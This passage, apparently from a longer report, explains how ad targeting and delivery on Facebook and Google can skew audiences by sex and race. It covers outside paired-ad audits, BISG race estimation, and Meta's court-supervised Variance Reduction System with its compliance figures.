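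Few advertisers would upload a list of 10,000 people of one gender or race, so the researchers also tested a more realistic case, an employer looking for people like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. Men made up 88 percent of the people shown an ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad audience, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second.

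As far as Sapiezynski and colleagues could tell, Facebook had removed the inputs it had promised to remove. They did not think it had built the tool incorrectly or broken the settlement.

### Why deleting a trait is not enough

The tool selects people who share whatever distinguishes the source list from other users. If the list is nearly all white, anything correlated with race will distinguish it, so the tool can produce a skewed audience without inferring anyone's race.

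No single feature has to track race closely. Suppose that a platform has 400 users in two towns, North and South, and knows only each user's town and supermarket. The Green supermarket is in the Black part of North and the white part of South, and the Red supermarket is the other way round:

| | Shops at Green | Shops at Red |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in North | 90 Black, 10 white | 10 Black, 90 white |
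| Lives in South | 10 Black, 90 white | 90 Black, 10 white |

Half the residents of each town and half the customers of each supermarket are Black. Someone who guessed users' race from either the town or the supermarket alone would be right half the time, but someone who used both would be right 90 percent of the time.

Weak clues to a user's race add up. Suppose half of users are Black and half are white, and each of ten otherwise unrelated features correctly indicates a user's race 60 percent of the time. If seven of them indicate that a user is Black and three that she is white, the odds that she is Black are about five to one. Real data are rarely this tidy, but a large platform has thousands of features to combine.

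This is a problem for any rule that examines inputs one at a time. In August 2019, HUD proposed a defence that would let a company defeat a disparate impact claim over a model by showing that the model was predictive and did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes. Sapiezynski and colleagues called this approach flawed. In the example, neither town nor supermarket looks like a close proxy for race, so a company that checked them separately could claim the defence for a model that sorted people by race almost perfectly.

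### How to look for a proxy

An auditor who can see a system's inputs can train a second model to predict the protected trait from them. If it does much better than chance, the inputs contain a proxy. The auditor needs to know the trait for at least a sample of people, which is why voter records are useful. The second model also has to be flexible enough to detect combinations of inputs. If it only added up the separate effects of town and supermarket, it would do no better than chance in the example, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that there was no proxy. Even when the second model predicts the trait well, the system may not use that information. For example, a landlord's files may reveal his applicants' ethnicity through their surnames, even though his screening software only reads their income.

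Outsiders who cannot see the inputs can still compare outcomes across groups, as Sapiezynski and colleagues did. This comparison can reveal a skew from any combination of features, but not which features caused it or whether the company had a good reason to use them. A comparison of totals can also miss steering, as a count of listings can. If a company advertised each town's homes to the local people who shopped at Green, the ads would reach 100 Black users and 100 white users, but most of the Black users would see homes in North and most of the white users would see homes in South.

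The closest method to a paired test is to change one input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. Changing the protected trait has no effect once the company has removed it from the inputs. An auditor can change a suspected proxy instead, but other inputs may carry the same information. For example, if a system excludes anyone who follows either of two Spanish-language channels, someone who follows both will still be excluded after the auditor removes one from their profile. Changing an input may also alter something that legitimately matters. A user who moves from North to South needs a home in a different place. Outsiders usually cannot run this test on an advertising platform because they can't rewrite years of a real user's activity.

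### Redfin's minimum prices

The same problem arises with a much simpler rule. Redfin, an online real estate broker, set a minimum price in each area and offered no service for homes listed below it. In October 2020, the National Fair Housing Alliance and nine of its member groups sued, alleging a disparate impact on people in mostly non-white areas. The rule used only price and location, but homes in those areas tend to be cheaper.

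The groups had compared Redfin's service in zip codes that were at least 70 percent white with those that were at least 70 percent minority. On one day in the Kansas City area, Redfin offered no service for 127 of 218 homes in the minority zip codes, or 58 percent. In the white zip codes, it offered no service for 14 percent of 4,550 homes, according to the Daily Herald's *Fair housing groups*, an Associated Press report on the complaint. Redfin's chief executive, Glenn Kelman, replied that the law allows a business to choose its customers by price. He said the company did not know how to sell the cheapest homes while paying its agents a living wage.

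That may be a legitimate reason to have a minimum, but it does not explain why the minimum varied by place. The groups alleged that it was $700,000 in Detroit and $250,000 in the mostly white suburbs around it. A $300,000 house would have qualified in the suburbs but not in the city, so the price of the house cannot explain the difference. Redfin might have had other reasons, such as higher costs in the city, but no court ruled on them.

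The parties settled in April 2022, and Redfin paid $4 million without admitting a violation. It agreed to drop its minimum price nationwide for five years, according to RESPA News. HousingWire's *Redfin settles Fair Housing Act lawsuit* explains that the company could still use price to decide whether its own agents or a partner firm's would handle a home. But it had to build a system to alert it whenever the price threshold in a mostly non-white area exceeded the one in a mostly white area of the same market. Redfin could keep using price, the disputed input, as long as it monitored one of its effects, whereas Facebook had removed inputs in 2019 without agreeing to any limit on the results.

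### What Meta allows now

Meta stopped offering Special Ad Audiences under its 2022 settlement with the government, and advertisers can no longer use lookalike audiences of any kind for housing ads. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, which the company updated in May 2026, lists the other restrictions. A housing ad in the United States must be open to all genders and to everyone 18 or older. Advertisers cannot target people by behaviour or demographics, and can choose interests only from a list Meta has approved. They cannot exclude any interest or place, or select a zip code or neighbourhood.

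Advertisers must include everything within at least 15 miles of any city, address or point they choose. A circle of that size covers about 700 square miles, roughly three times the area of Chicago, so advertisers cannot use it to target a single neighbourhood. But they could centre it on a distant suburb to exclude the city.

Advertisers can still use uploaded lists for housing ads. Since 2025, an advertiser who does so has had to certify that it complies with Meta's terms, according to Meta's *Version 22.0*, and Meta has said it would make some lists ineligible. The landlord with nearly all-white records might still be able to use them. Diane Houk, the lawyer who led the 2018 suit, objected to Facebook's earlier certification screens because an advertiser could lie. Advertisers who don't upload a list now have little control over who is eligible to see a housing ad, so most of the selection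 happens in delivery.

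## How ad delivery skews an audience and how outsiders detect it

When someone scrolling through Facebook or Instagram reaches a space for an ad, Meta holds an auction to fill it. Any ad whose targeting fits that user can compete. The highest bidder does not always win, because Meta also considers how it predicts the user will respond to each ad. An ad's actual audience consists of the users whose auctions it wins.

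### The auction

Meta gives each competing ad a score, its total value, and shows the user the ad with the highest one. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The advertiser bid is the amount offered for an action such as a click. Most advertisers only set a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to take the action, so multiplying it by the bid gives the expected value of showing that user the ad once. The ad quality score rates the content, including the image and text. Meta's software controls all three terms, and advertisers do not find out what Meta bid for each user. For housing ads, Meta now also multiplies the bid by a factor it introduced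 under the 2022 settlement.

Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment to every adult in a city, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open the app once that day. The landlord bids $20 per click, and the ad's quality score is worth 5 cents. Meta predicts that a man will click 2 percent of the time and a woman 1 percent. The ad's total value is then $20 × 0.02 + $0.05 = $0.45 for a man and $0.25 for a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to have any value from zero to 50 cents, the landlord wins 90 percent of the auctions for men and 50 percent of those for women, so the ad reaches 900 men and 500 women. Women are half of the eligible audience but only 36 percent of the people who see the ad, even though the landlord did not target men and the predictions differ by only one percentage point.

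Competition among advertisers could produce the same audience. Suppose Meta predicts that men and women are equally likely to click, so the ad is worth 45 cents for everyone, but shops bid heavily to reach women. The best rival ad for a woman may then be worth anything up to 90 cents. The landlord again wins 90 percent of the auctions for men and 50 percent of those for women.

An auditor who looked only at this ad could not tell which explanation was right. But she could run a second ad at the same time, with the same audience and budget, that Meta expects men and women to click equally often, 2 percent of the time:

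| | Prediction causes the skew | Competition causes the skew |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment ad | 900 men, 500 women (36% women) | 900 men, 500 women (36% women) |
| Second ad | 900 men, 900 women (50% women) | 900 men, 500 women (36% women) |
| Gap between the ads | 14 points | None |

Researchers call this a paired-ad audit. It reverses the classic paired test, because the people stay the same and the ads differ.

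### Users who cost more to reach

Both causes operate in practice. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology that reached more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click. They suspected that women were more expensive to reach. Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 percent of the audience at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones. An advertiser with a small budget may therefore unintentionally reach fewer women than men.

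In their other experiments, Ali and colleagues ran the ads they were comparing at the same time and with the same budget, so that competition would affect them equally.

### One audience, different ads

When HUD charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, the company replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part. Within days, Ali and colleagues published their audit, for which they had spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads.

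The researchers began with two ads unrelated to housing, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. To set the audiences, they uploaded lists of a million random phone numbers, and Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. The people shown the bodybuilding ad were over 75 percent men on average, and those shown the cosmetics ad were over 90 percent women. The researchers then stripped both ads down to a link and a blank image and put the parts back one at a time. The headline and text made little difference, but the image restored nearly all of the skew.

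The skew was there from the start, which suggests that it didn't come from Facebook adjusting to who clicked on each ad. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the audiences also swapped within an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

The researchers then made images 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. When they targeted the ads at all U.S. users, those with hidden stereotypically masculine images reached an audience that was about 58 percent men, compared with 44 percent for those with feminine images. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was apparently classifying each image and predicting whom it would interest.

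Facebook does not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues used location as a proxy. From North Carolina's voter records, they took 400,000 white voters in the Raleigh and Wilmington areas and 400,000 Black voters in the Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville areas, and uploaded them as a single list. If Facebook reported 300 viewers in the Raleigh and Wilmington areas and 700 in the others, about 30 percent of the viewers were white. They also built a list with the races swapped, in case people in Charlotte and Raleigh liked different ads regardless of race. About 10 percent of the ads' viewers were outside these areas, so the researchers could not classify them.

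Researchers targeted the same audience with ads for eleven kinds of job, using five images for each. The people who saw the ads for lumber jobs were over 90 percent men and over 70 percent white. Those who saw the ads for janitors were over 65 percent women and over 75 percent Black.

The housing ads linked to real listings in North Carolina and varied by price and by whether the home was for rent or for sale. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27 percent for luxury rentals to 49 percent for cheap houses for sale. The gender makeup of the audience varied little between ads.

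The audit showed that delivery depended on an ad's content, but a platform could still defend the result. More men than women may have logging experience, and Black and white users may be looking to buy cheap houses at different rates. If Facebook was only matching ads to people who could use them, the skew might be lawful.

### Jobs that need the same skills

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, removed one of these defences. They paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies or in industries that employ different proportions of women:

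| Job | Employer expected to skew male | Employer expected to skew female |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men, in figures from its British business) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 18% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers) |

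Someone qualified to deliver for Domino's is generally qualified to deliver for Instacart, so if the Instacart ad reaches a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, qualifications are a poor explanation. More likely, the platform has learned who works for or responds to each company and is repeating that pattern.

The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using lists of roughly 800,000 to 950,000 North Carolina voters, about half men and half women. LinkedIn matched about 12 percent of the names to accounts. Because LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, the researchers took men from one half of the state's counties and women from the other. They ran each pair of ads three times with different lists, spending $50 on each ad and almost $5,000 in total.

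To judge whether a gap could be chance, they used a Z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in samples of that size:

*Z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of women among the viewers of each ad, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of viewers, and *p* is the share of women in the two groups combined. A *Z* above 1.96 counts as significant. On LinkedIn, one run of the Instacart ad reached 232 women and 194 men, and the matching Domino's ad reached 233 women and 241 men. The shares of women were 54.5 and 49.2 percent, which gives a *Z* of about 1.6, so chance could explain the gap. With ten times as many viewers and the same shares, *Z* would have been about 5.

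On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant skew, and each ad reached relatively more of the gender that already dominated at that employer or in its industry. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant skew, and it barely crossed the threshold. But the test could have missed smaller skews, because with samples as small as those in the driver example, a gap of less than about 6.5 points would not have been significant. LinkedIn also hid the location of more than 40 percent of the people who saw those two ads, so the researchers could not infer their gender. The LinkedIn results still suggest that a platform can deliver job ads without skews as large as Facebook's.

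Facebook might have attributed the skew to the researchers' choice of ad objective, which favored users likely to act on the ad. For some jobs, those users may be mostly men. So Imana and colleagues reran the Facebook ads with an objective that only maximizes the number of viewers. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant skew. The choice of objective seems to explain only part of the skew.

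### Colleges with different students

The same three researchers then looked at race in the delivery of education ads, which Meta's promised changes did not cover. Meta changed its delivery of housing ads in January 2023 and of job and credit ads later that year, so the results from 2019 and 2021 describe an older system.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones: Strayer University with Colorado State, American InterContinental with Fort Hays State, and Monroe College with Arizona State. Black students make up 25 percent of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public colleges. For-profit colleges have historically recruited heavily among minorities, and their students tend to earn less and default on loans more often than comparable students elsewhere.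 All six colleges admit about half of their applicants or more and offer part-time degrees online, so neither grades nor distance should matter much.

Each audience consisted of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina, again divided by region. The researchers spent $50 on each ad and ran the pairs between April 2023 and April 2024, once with each audience and once with the regions swapped. They used neutral images, such as a campus or a logo. Because they had predicted the direction of the skew, they used a one-sided Z-test with a threshold of 1.64. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the difference was significant in five.

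They then used images of students taken from the colleges' own advertising. Most of the faces were Black in the for-profit colleges' ads and white in the public colleges' ads. The skew grew for every pair of colleges. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 percentage points to 11. The pattern was similar for schools whose recruitment or marketing had drawn legal scrutiny. An ad for DeVry University reached an audience that was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for the Colorado State ad that ran alongside it.

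This looks more like steering than exclusion. Meta still showed Black users college ads, but relatively more of them were for colleges with poorer prospects, much as the agent in the Brentwood test gave the Black tester more listings but in a different place.

The colleges are not as well matched as the jobs, however. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges differ in reputation and in how familiar they are to different groups. A Black user whose cousin went to Strayer may have an interest in it that a white user with the same grades lacks. The audit shows that Meta's algorithm treated the two colleges' ads differently by race, but it cannot rule out that the algorithm was responding to such an interest.

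The researchers also repeated the experiment using whole states, with Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, and then the reverse. The audience for one for-profit college's ad was 52 percent Black in the first arrangement and 70 percent Black in the second. This 18-point difference was apparently due to where people lived or something connected with it. Because a single percentage from this method means little, auditors rely on the difference between two ads that ran together.

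### What later audits found

Researchers have since used paired ads to test Meta's remedy. Others have looked for skew in real campaigns, where they usually cannot run a second ad for comparison.

In the most recent such audit, *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men made up 55 percent of the ad views in a campaign designed to maximize clicks, counting only views for which Google had inferred a gender. They made up just under 49 percent in a second campaign, which was designed to maximize further activity on the agency's website.

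The researchers then ran separate ads for men and women and split the budget almost equally between them. In the campaign for clicks, men still accounted for 52 percent of views because each view by a woman cost more. This fits what Ali and colleagues found when they varied the budget on Facebook. Without paired ads, Corpus and Koenecke could not determine how much of the original skew came from competition and how much from Google's predictions. Men had clicked on the ads more often, which could lead a system that optimises for clicks to favour them. Google also had no gender label for some users, so the 55 percent figure excludes them.

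### Guessing race from a name and an address

Only a few states publish voter records that list race. Elsewhere, auditors often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. Meta also applies BISG to users' surnames and zip codes to estimate the racial make-up of an ad's audience, according to *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta staff (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

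BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the surname, which the Census Bureau publishes for common names, and updates it using Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / sum of the same product over all races

P(place | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the place. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

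Take a woman whose surname belongs to Black people 50 percent of the time, white people 40 percent and others 10 percent. Her zip code is home to 8 of every 100,000 Black Americans but only 2 of every 100,000 people in each of the other groups. These figures are invented:

| | Share of people with her surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 80% |
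| White | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Other | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 4% |

If she moved to a zip code that is home to 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 people in each other group, the products would be 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5, and the probability that she is Black would fall to 17 percent.

An auditor building an audience has to turn these probabilities into labels, for instance by labelling anyone above 50 percent as Black. Even if the 80 percent is exactly right, one in five people with this surname and zip code will get the wrong label.

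Real errors can be much larger. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. With a cutoff of 50 percent, 47 percent of the people BISG labelled Black were white, and another 3 percent belonged to other groups. Among those it labelled white, 14 percent were Black. With a cutoff of 70 percent, 38 percent of those labelled Black were white. But a higher cutoff also excludes more people whose names are weak evidence of their race, which leaves the auditor a smaller audience to test.

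The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, wrong labels always make a real skew look smaller and do not create one where there is none. They had at first expected such errors to exaggerate skew as often as they hide it.

Suppose an auditor targets two ads at 10,000 people labelled Black and 10,000 labelled white. The platform shows the neutral ad to 10 percent of users of either race, and the skewed ad to 8 percent of Black users and 12 percent of white users. If the labels are correct, 800 Black users and 1,200 white users see the skewed ad, so its audience is 40 percent Black. The neutral ad's audience is 50 percent Black, a gap of 10 percentage points.

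Suppose that half of the people labelled Black are white and 15 percent of those labelled white are Black, close to the error rates in North Carolina. The skewed ad reaches 1,000 people labelled Black (400 Black and 600 white) and 1,140 labelled white (120 Black and 1,020 white). The auditor concludes that the audience is 47 percent Black and measures a gap of about 3 points. If both lists were a quarter of the size, she could not distinguish that gap from chance, but with correct labels she would still detect the skew easily.

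In their simulations, Imana and colleagues found that an auditor with an audience of 10,000 would not notice if the platform delivered an ad to Black users at anywhere from 74 to 92 percent of the normal rate and to white users at a correspondingly higher rate. They propose that the auditor measure BISG's error rates on people whose race is known, use those rates with the platform's totals to work out how skewed the delivery must have been, and adjust the viewer counts. In the simulations, this correction detected the skews that the uncorrected method had missed.

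No one has yet tested the correction with real ads, and it may make results look more certain than they are. It scales a 3-point gap back up towards 10 points, which also magnifies any random error in the 3 points. The significance test does not account for this, and Imana and colleagues say they modelled only the expected error, not its variability. A corrected result near the significance threshold is therefore weak evidence.

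The proof also assumes that the platform's skew follows people's true race. If the platform reacts to zip codes directly, it may treat a white woman in a mostly Black neighbourhood much as it treats her neighbours. BISG may also mislabel her as Black because of where she lives, so its errors would no longer be independent of the skew. The researchers leave that case to future work.

### What a paired-ad audit proves

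Paired ads run at the same hours with the same budget, eligible audience and rival advertisers. If one reaches a significantly larger share of women or Black users, none of these factors can easily explain the difference, so the platform's algorithm must have treated the ads differently. An outsider can show this with a voter file and a few hundred dollars, without seeing the platform's code.

The audit does not reveal why the algorithm delivered the ads this way. The transparent images showed that Facebook was classifying pictures, but not which users it then looked for or what data it had learned from. The algorithm may also have skewed delivery without making different predictions for men and women. Ali and colleagues found that ads with bigger budgets reached more women. An ad that Meta rates more highly for everyone might likewise win more auctions for users who cost more to reach, and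 so reach more women than the ad it was paired with. This could matter when a gap is only a few points, but it cannot plausibly explain the gap between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, or why the job ads on Facebook matched the existing workforce in every pair.

Comparing two ads also hides any skew they share. In the apartment example, when competition caused the skew, both ads reached an audience that was only 36 percent women, so the gap between them was zero. A paired-ad audit would not count this skew, even though a woman who never sees the ad because a shoe shop outbid the landlord still misses out on the apartment.

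These audits also cannot show how many people are affected. Unlike HUD's national studies, they do not use a random sample. The researchers chose ads that they expected to show a skew, so finding one in five of six college runs does not mean that five of six college ads are skewed. Ali and colleagues say they cannot generalize from their housing ads to housing ads as a whole. The platforms report only totals, so the researchers cannot name anyone who missed an ad because of race or gender, the way Newsday could name Colpa.

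A platform may try to justify a skew that an audit finds. Pairing similar jobs makes it hard for the platform to argue that it was matching people to work they could do. It could still argue that users have different interests and that showing people ads they are likely to click serves everyone. Imana and colleagues argue that, under the theory of disparate impact, an unequal outcome is enough to require an explanation from the platform. A civil rights group has since sued Meta over its delivery of education ads.

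## How Meta's variance reduction system works

On 21 June 2022, three years after HUD charged Facebook with discrimination, the Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, and filed a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case over algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Like HUD's charge, the suit covered both targeting and delivery. The government alleged that Meta fed information about users' sex and race into the algorithms that predict which ads are most relevant to each user. It said these algorithms made the actual audiences of housing ads differ from the audiences eligible to see them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach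 Key Agreement*.

Meta denied any wrongdoing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to end Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to give the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option for those ads.

The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. The more important term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, which would make the people who saw a housing ad more closely match the people eligible to see it by sex and estimated race. Unlike the 2019 settlement, this one required Meta to meet numerical targets. An outside reviewer would check its results every four months, and a federal court would settle disputes.

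The parties signed the settlement before agreeing on the targets. If they had failed to agree, the settlement would have become void and the government could have gone back to court. They agreed after a short extension, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the court the targets in a letter on 9 January 2023. The agreement extended the settlement, and the court's oversight, to 27 June 2026. The government gave up its existing claims and promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations during that time.

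### Measuring the gap

The settlement counts a user as part of an ad's eligible audience if she fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It then weights each user by the number of ads she saw in that time. For any group, such as women:

eligible ratio = ads of any kind shown to eligible women in the past 30 days / ads of any kind shown to the whole eligible audience in the past 30 days

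delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to women / all impressions of this ad

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over all groups

Take the landlord whose apartment ad reached 900 men and 500 women, one impression each. If the eligible men and women had seen equally many ads over the past month, each group's eligible ratio is 50 percent. Women's delivery ratio is 500 / 1,400, or 35.7 percent, and men's is 64.3 percent:

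variance = ½ × (|0.500 − 0.357| + |0.500 − 0.643|) = 0.143

To match the baseline, Meta would have had to show the ad to 700 men and 700 women. That means moving 200 of the 1,400 impressions, or 14.3 percent, from men to women. The formula halves the sum of the differences because adding them up counts each of those 200 impressions twice, once in the men's surplus and once in the women's shortfall.

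The weighting can change the result considerably. If each eligible man had seen 30 ads in the past month and each woman 20, women's eligible ratio would be 40 percent, even though half of the eligible users were women. The same 900 men and 500 women would then give a variance of only 4.3 percent.

For race, Meta uses four groups. Here is an invented ad with 1,000 impressions:

| | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
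|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| Hispanic | 25% | 21% | −4 points |
| White | 45% | 53% | +8 points |
| Other | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

The absolute differences add up to 20 percentage points, and the variance is half of that, or 10 percent. To match the baseline, Meta would have to move 100 impressions, taking 80 from white users and 20 from the "other" group and giving 60 to Black users and 40 to Hispanic users. Without that change, Black users get 140 impressions instead of 200, which is 30 percent fewer than the baseline. The variance can be small even when a small group loses a large share of its impressions. An ad that reached nobody in a group with an eligible ratio of 5 percent could still have a variance of 5 percent.

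The court papers call this measure the Earth Mover's Distance, and Timmaraju and colleagues call it the shuffle distance. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race using BISG with a 50 percent cutoff.

### The targets

Even if Meta delivered ads at random, some would miss the baseline by chance. If an ad had 300 impressions and each was equally likely to go to a man or a woman, its variance would exceed 5 percent about 7 percent of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this would almost never happen. The settlement therefore sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a threshold, and makes them slightly lower when smaller ads count. These are the final targets, which applied from the end of 2023:

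| | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions | All ads with at least 300 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of at most 10% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, variance of at most 5% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, variance of at most 10% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, variance of at most 5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

Meta had until then to reach them in three stages. For example, the first target in the top row for larger ads was 82.6 percent, for April 2023.

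The targets allow more variance than is needed to account for chance. Nearly one in five of the larger ads can have a racial variance above 10 percent, with no limit on how far above. The targets exclude ads with fewer than 300 impressions. They also don't cover religion, disability or familial status, although the Act protects them too.

### From measurement to bid

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how the system was to work during a campaign:

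1. The ad runs without adjustment until it has received a set number of impressions.
2. The system counts those impressions by group, adds random noise to the counts and compares them with the baseline.
3. Each time the ad enters an auction, a trained program called a policy takes the latest comparison and a summary of the person who might see the ad. It then decides whether to adjust the bid.
4. After the same number of further impressions, the system measures again and the policy uses the new result. This continues until the campaign ends.

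The noise protects individuals. If the count of Black viewers rose from 140 to 141 after one woman saw the ad, anyone who knew she was the only new viewer would learn how Meta had classified her. With noise, the recorded figure might be 137 or 146. Meta adds new noise to each batch of impressions, so the total error grows, but more slowly than the number of impressions. An ad with four times as many batches has half the relative error. Small campaigns are therefore harder to measure, and they also end before the system has much time to correct them.

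In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe, the policy receives only an indication of whether women, or each racial group, are currently getting more or less than their share of the ad. The policy never receives the size of the variance or the viewer's age, sex or estimated race.

The summary of the viewer is a list of numbers that another model produces from her past activity. Meta trained this model to predict which ads people click, and excluded inputs that stated a protected trait or were derived from one. Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably still correlate with demographics. The system needs this correlation to tell which viewers are likely to belong to the group it is under-serving. The same kind of proxy kept Special Ad Audiences skewed, but this system uses it to reduce skew.

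To change the outcome of an auction, the system multiplies the advertiser's part of the ad's total value. The landlord's ad was worth 45 cents in an auction for a man and 25 cents in one for a woman, including 5 cents for quality. Let the multiplier be 1.5 when the system raises a bid and 0.75 when it lowers one. The ad would then be worth the same for both:

woman: $0.20 × 1.5 + $0.05 = $0.35

man: $0.40 × 0.75 + $0.05 = $0.35

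If rival ads were worth anywhere from zero to 50 cents, the landlord would win 70 percent of the auctions for each group and reach 700 men and 700 women. But the policy has to work from the summaries. If those led it to treat one in five men as a woman and one in five women as a man, the ad would reach 760 men and 640 women, a variance of 4.3 percent, compared with 14.3 percent without the system.

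The real multipliers are also fixed numbers. Meta's engineers set the upward multiplier so that it would have lifted a housing ad to the top about 40 percent of the time in past auctions. The downward multiplier would have dropped an ad to the bottom about 85 percent of the time.

Meta trained separate policies for sex and race, and the system raises a bid only if both policies select a higher one. Suppose women and Black users are both getting less than their share of an ad. If the next viewer's summary resembles those of white women, the policy for sex selects a higher bid but the policy for race does not, so the bid stays the same. Timmaraju and colleagues also tested a version that lowers the bid whenever the system would otherwise leave it unchanged. That version would apparently make this viewer less likely to see the ad, even though women were already seeing too little of it.

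The system acts on any gap between an ad's audience and the baseline, whatever the cause. This includes gaps caused by competition between advertisers, which a paired-ad audit can miss.

### Training the policy

Meta used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a score, called the reward. Meta ran the trials in a simulator that re-ran auctions from its logs, so early mistakes didn't affect real ads.

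The simulator raised bids at random and recorded who then saw the ads. At the end of each batch, it calculated a reward by adding one point for every impression that went to an under-served group and subtracting one for every impression that went to an over-served group. If women were under-served and men over-served, a batch with seven impressions to women and three to men earned a reward of 7 − 3 = 4, before noise was added.

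The reward covers a whole batch, but the policy acts on one viewer at a time. Timmaraju and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to score each viewer, using only the viewer's summary and the direction of the variance, so that the scores in a batch added up to its reward. One batch reveals little about any individual in it, but over many batches the network can learn which kinds of summary tend to come with higher rewards, much as someone could work out a shop's prices from enough receipts that listed the items but gave only the total. Once the network is trained, the policy raises a bid when the viewer's score is positive.

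The training data could have contained more cases where women were under-served than cases where men were. The engineers therefore used every batch twice, reversing the direction of the variance and recalculating the reward the second time.

They then tested the system on real ads for two weeks and compared the results with those of a control group. The table gives the reduction in the share of ads with a variance above 10 percent:

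| | Sex, simulator | Sex, real ads | Race, simulator | Race, real ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only raises bids | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| System raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

Both versions did worse on real ads than in simulation. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of running the system live and to differences between the simulator and real auctions. The live system also works with delayed measurements, so it may keep favouring a group for a while after the gap has closed. Imana and colleagues, who evaluated the system in 2025, report that the version Meta deployed both raises and lowers bids.

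Meta (2023) announced the system's launch on the day the parties filed their targets. Meta first applied it to housing ads in the United States, for sex and estimated race, and planned to add age later.

### What Guidehouse checked

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved it. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse data on each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The data for each ad included a scrambled identification number, the numbers used to calculate the eligible and delivery ratios for each group, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad, calculated the coverage and compared it with the targets. If Meta had missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the government could have started the dispute process that led back to the court.

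The first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), covered January to April 2023, and the later ones have the same title. By January 2025, the Justice Department listed five. Four of them give these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| | Jan–Apr 2023 | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 91.7% |
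| Sex, at most 5% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
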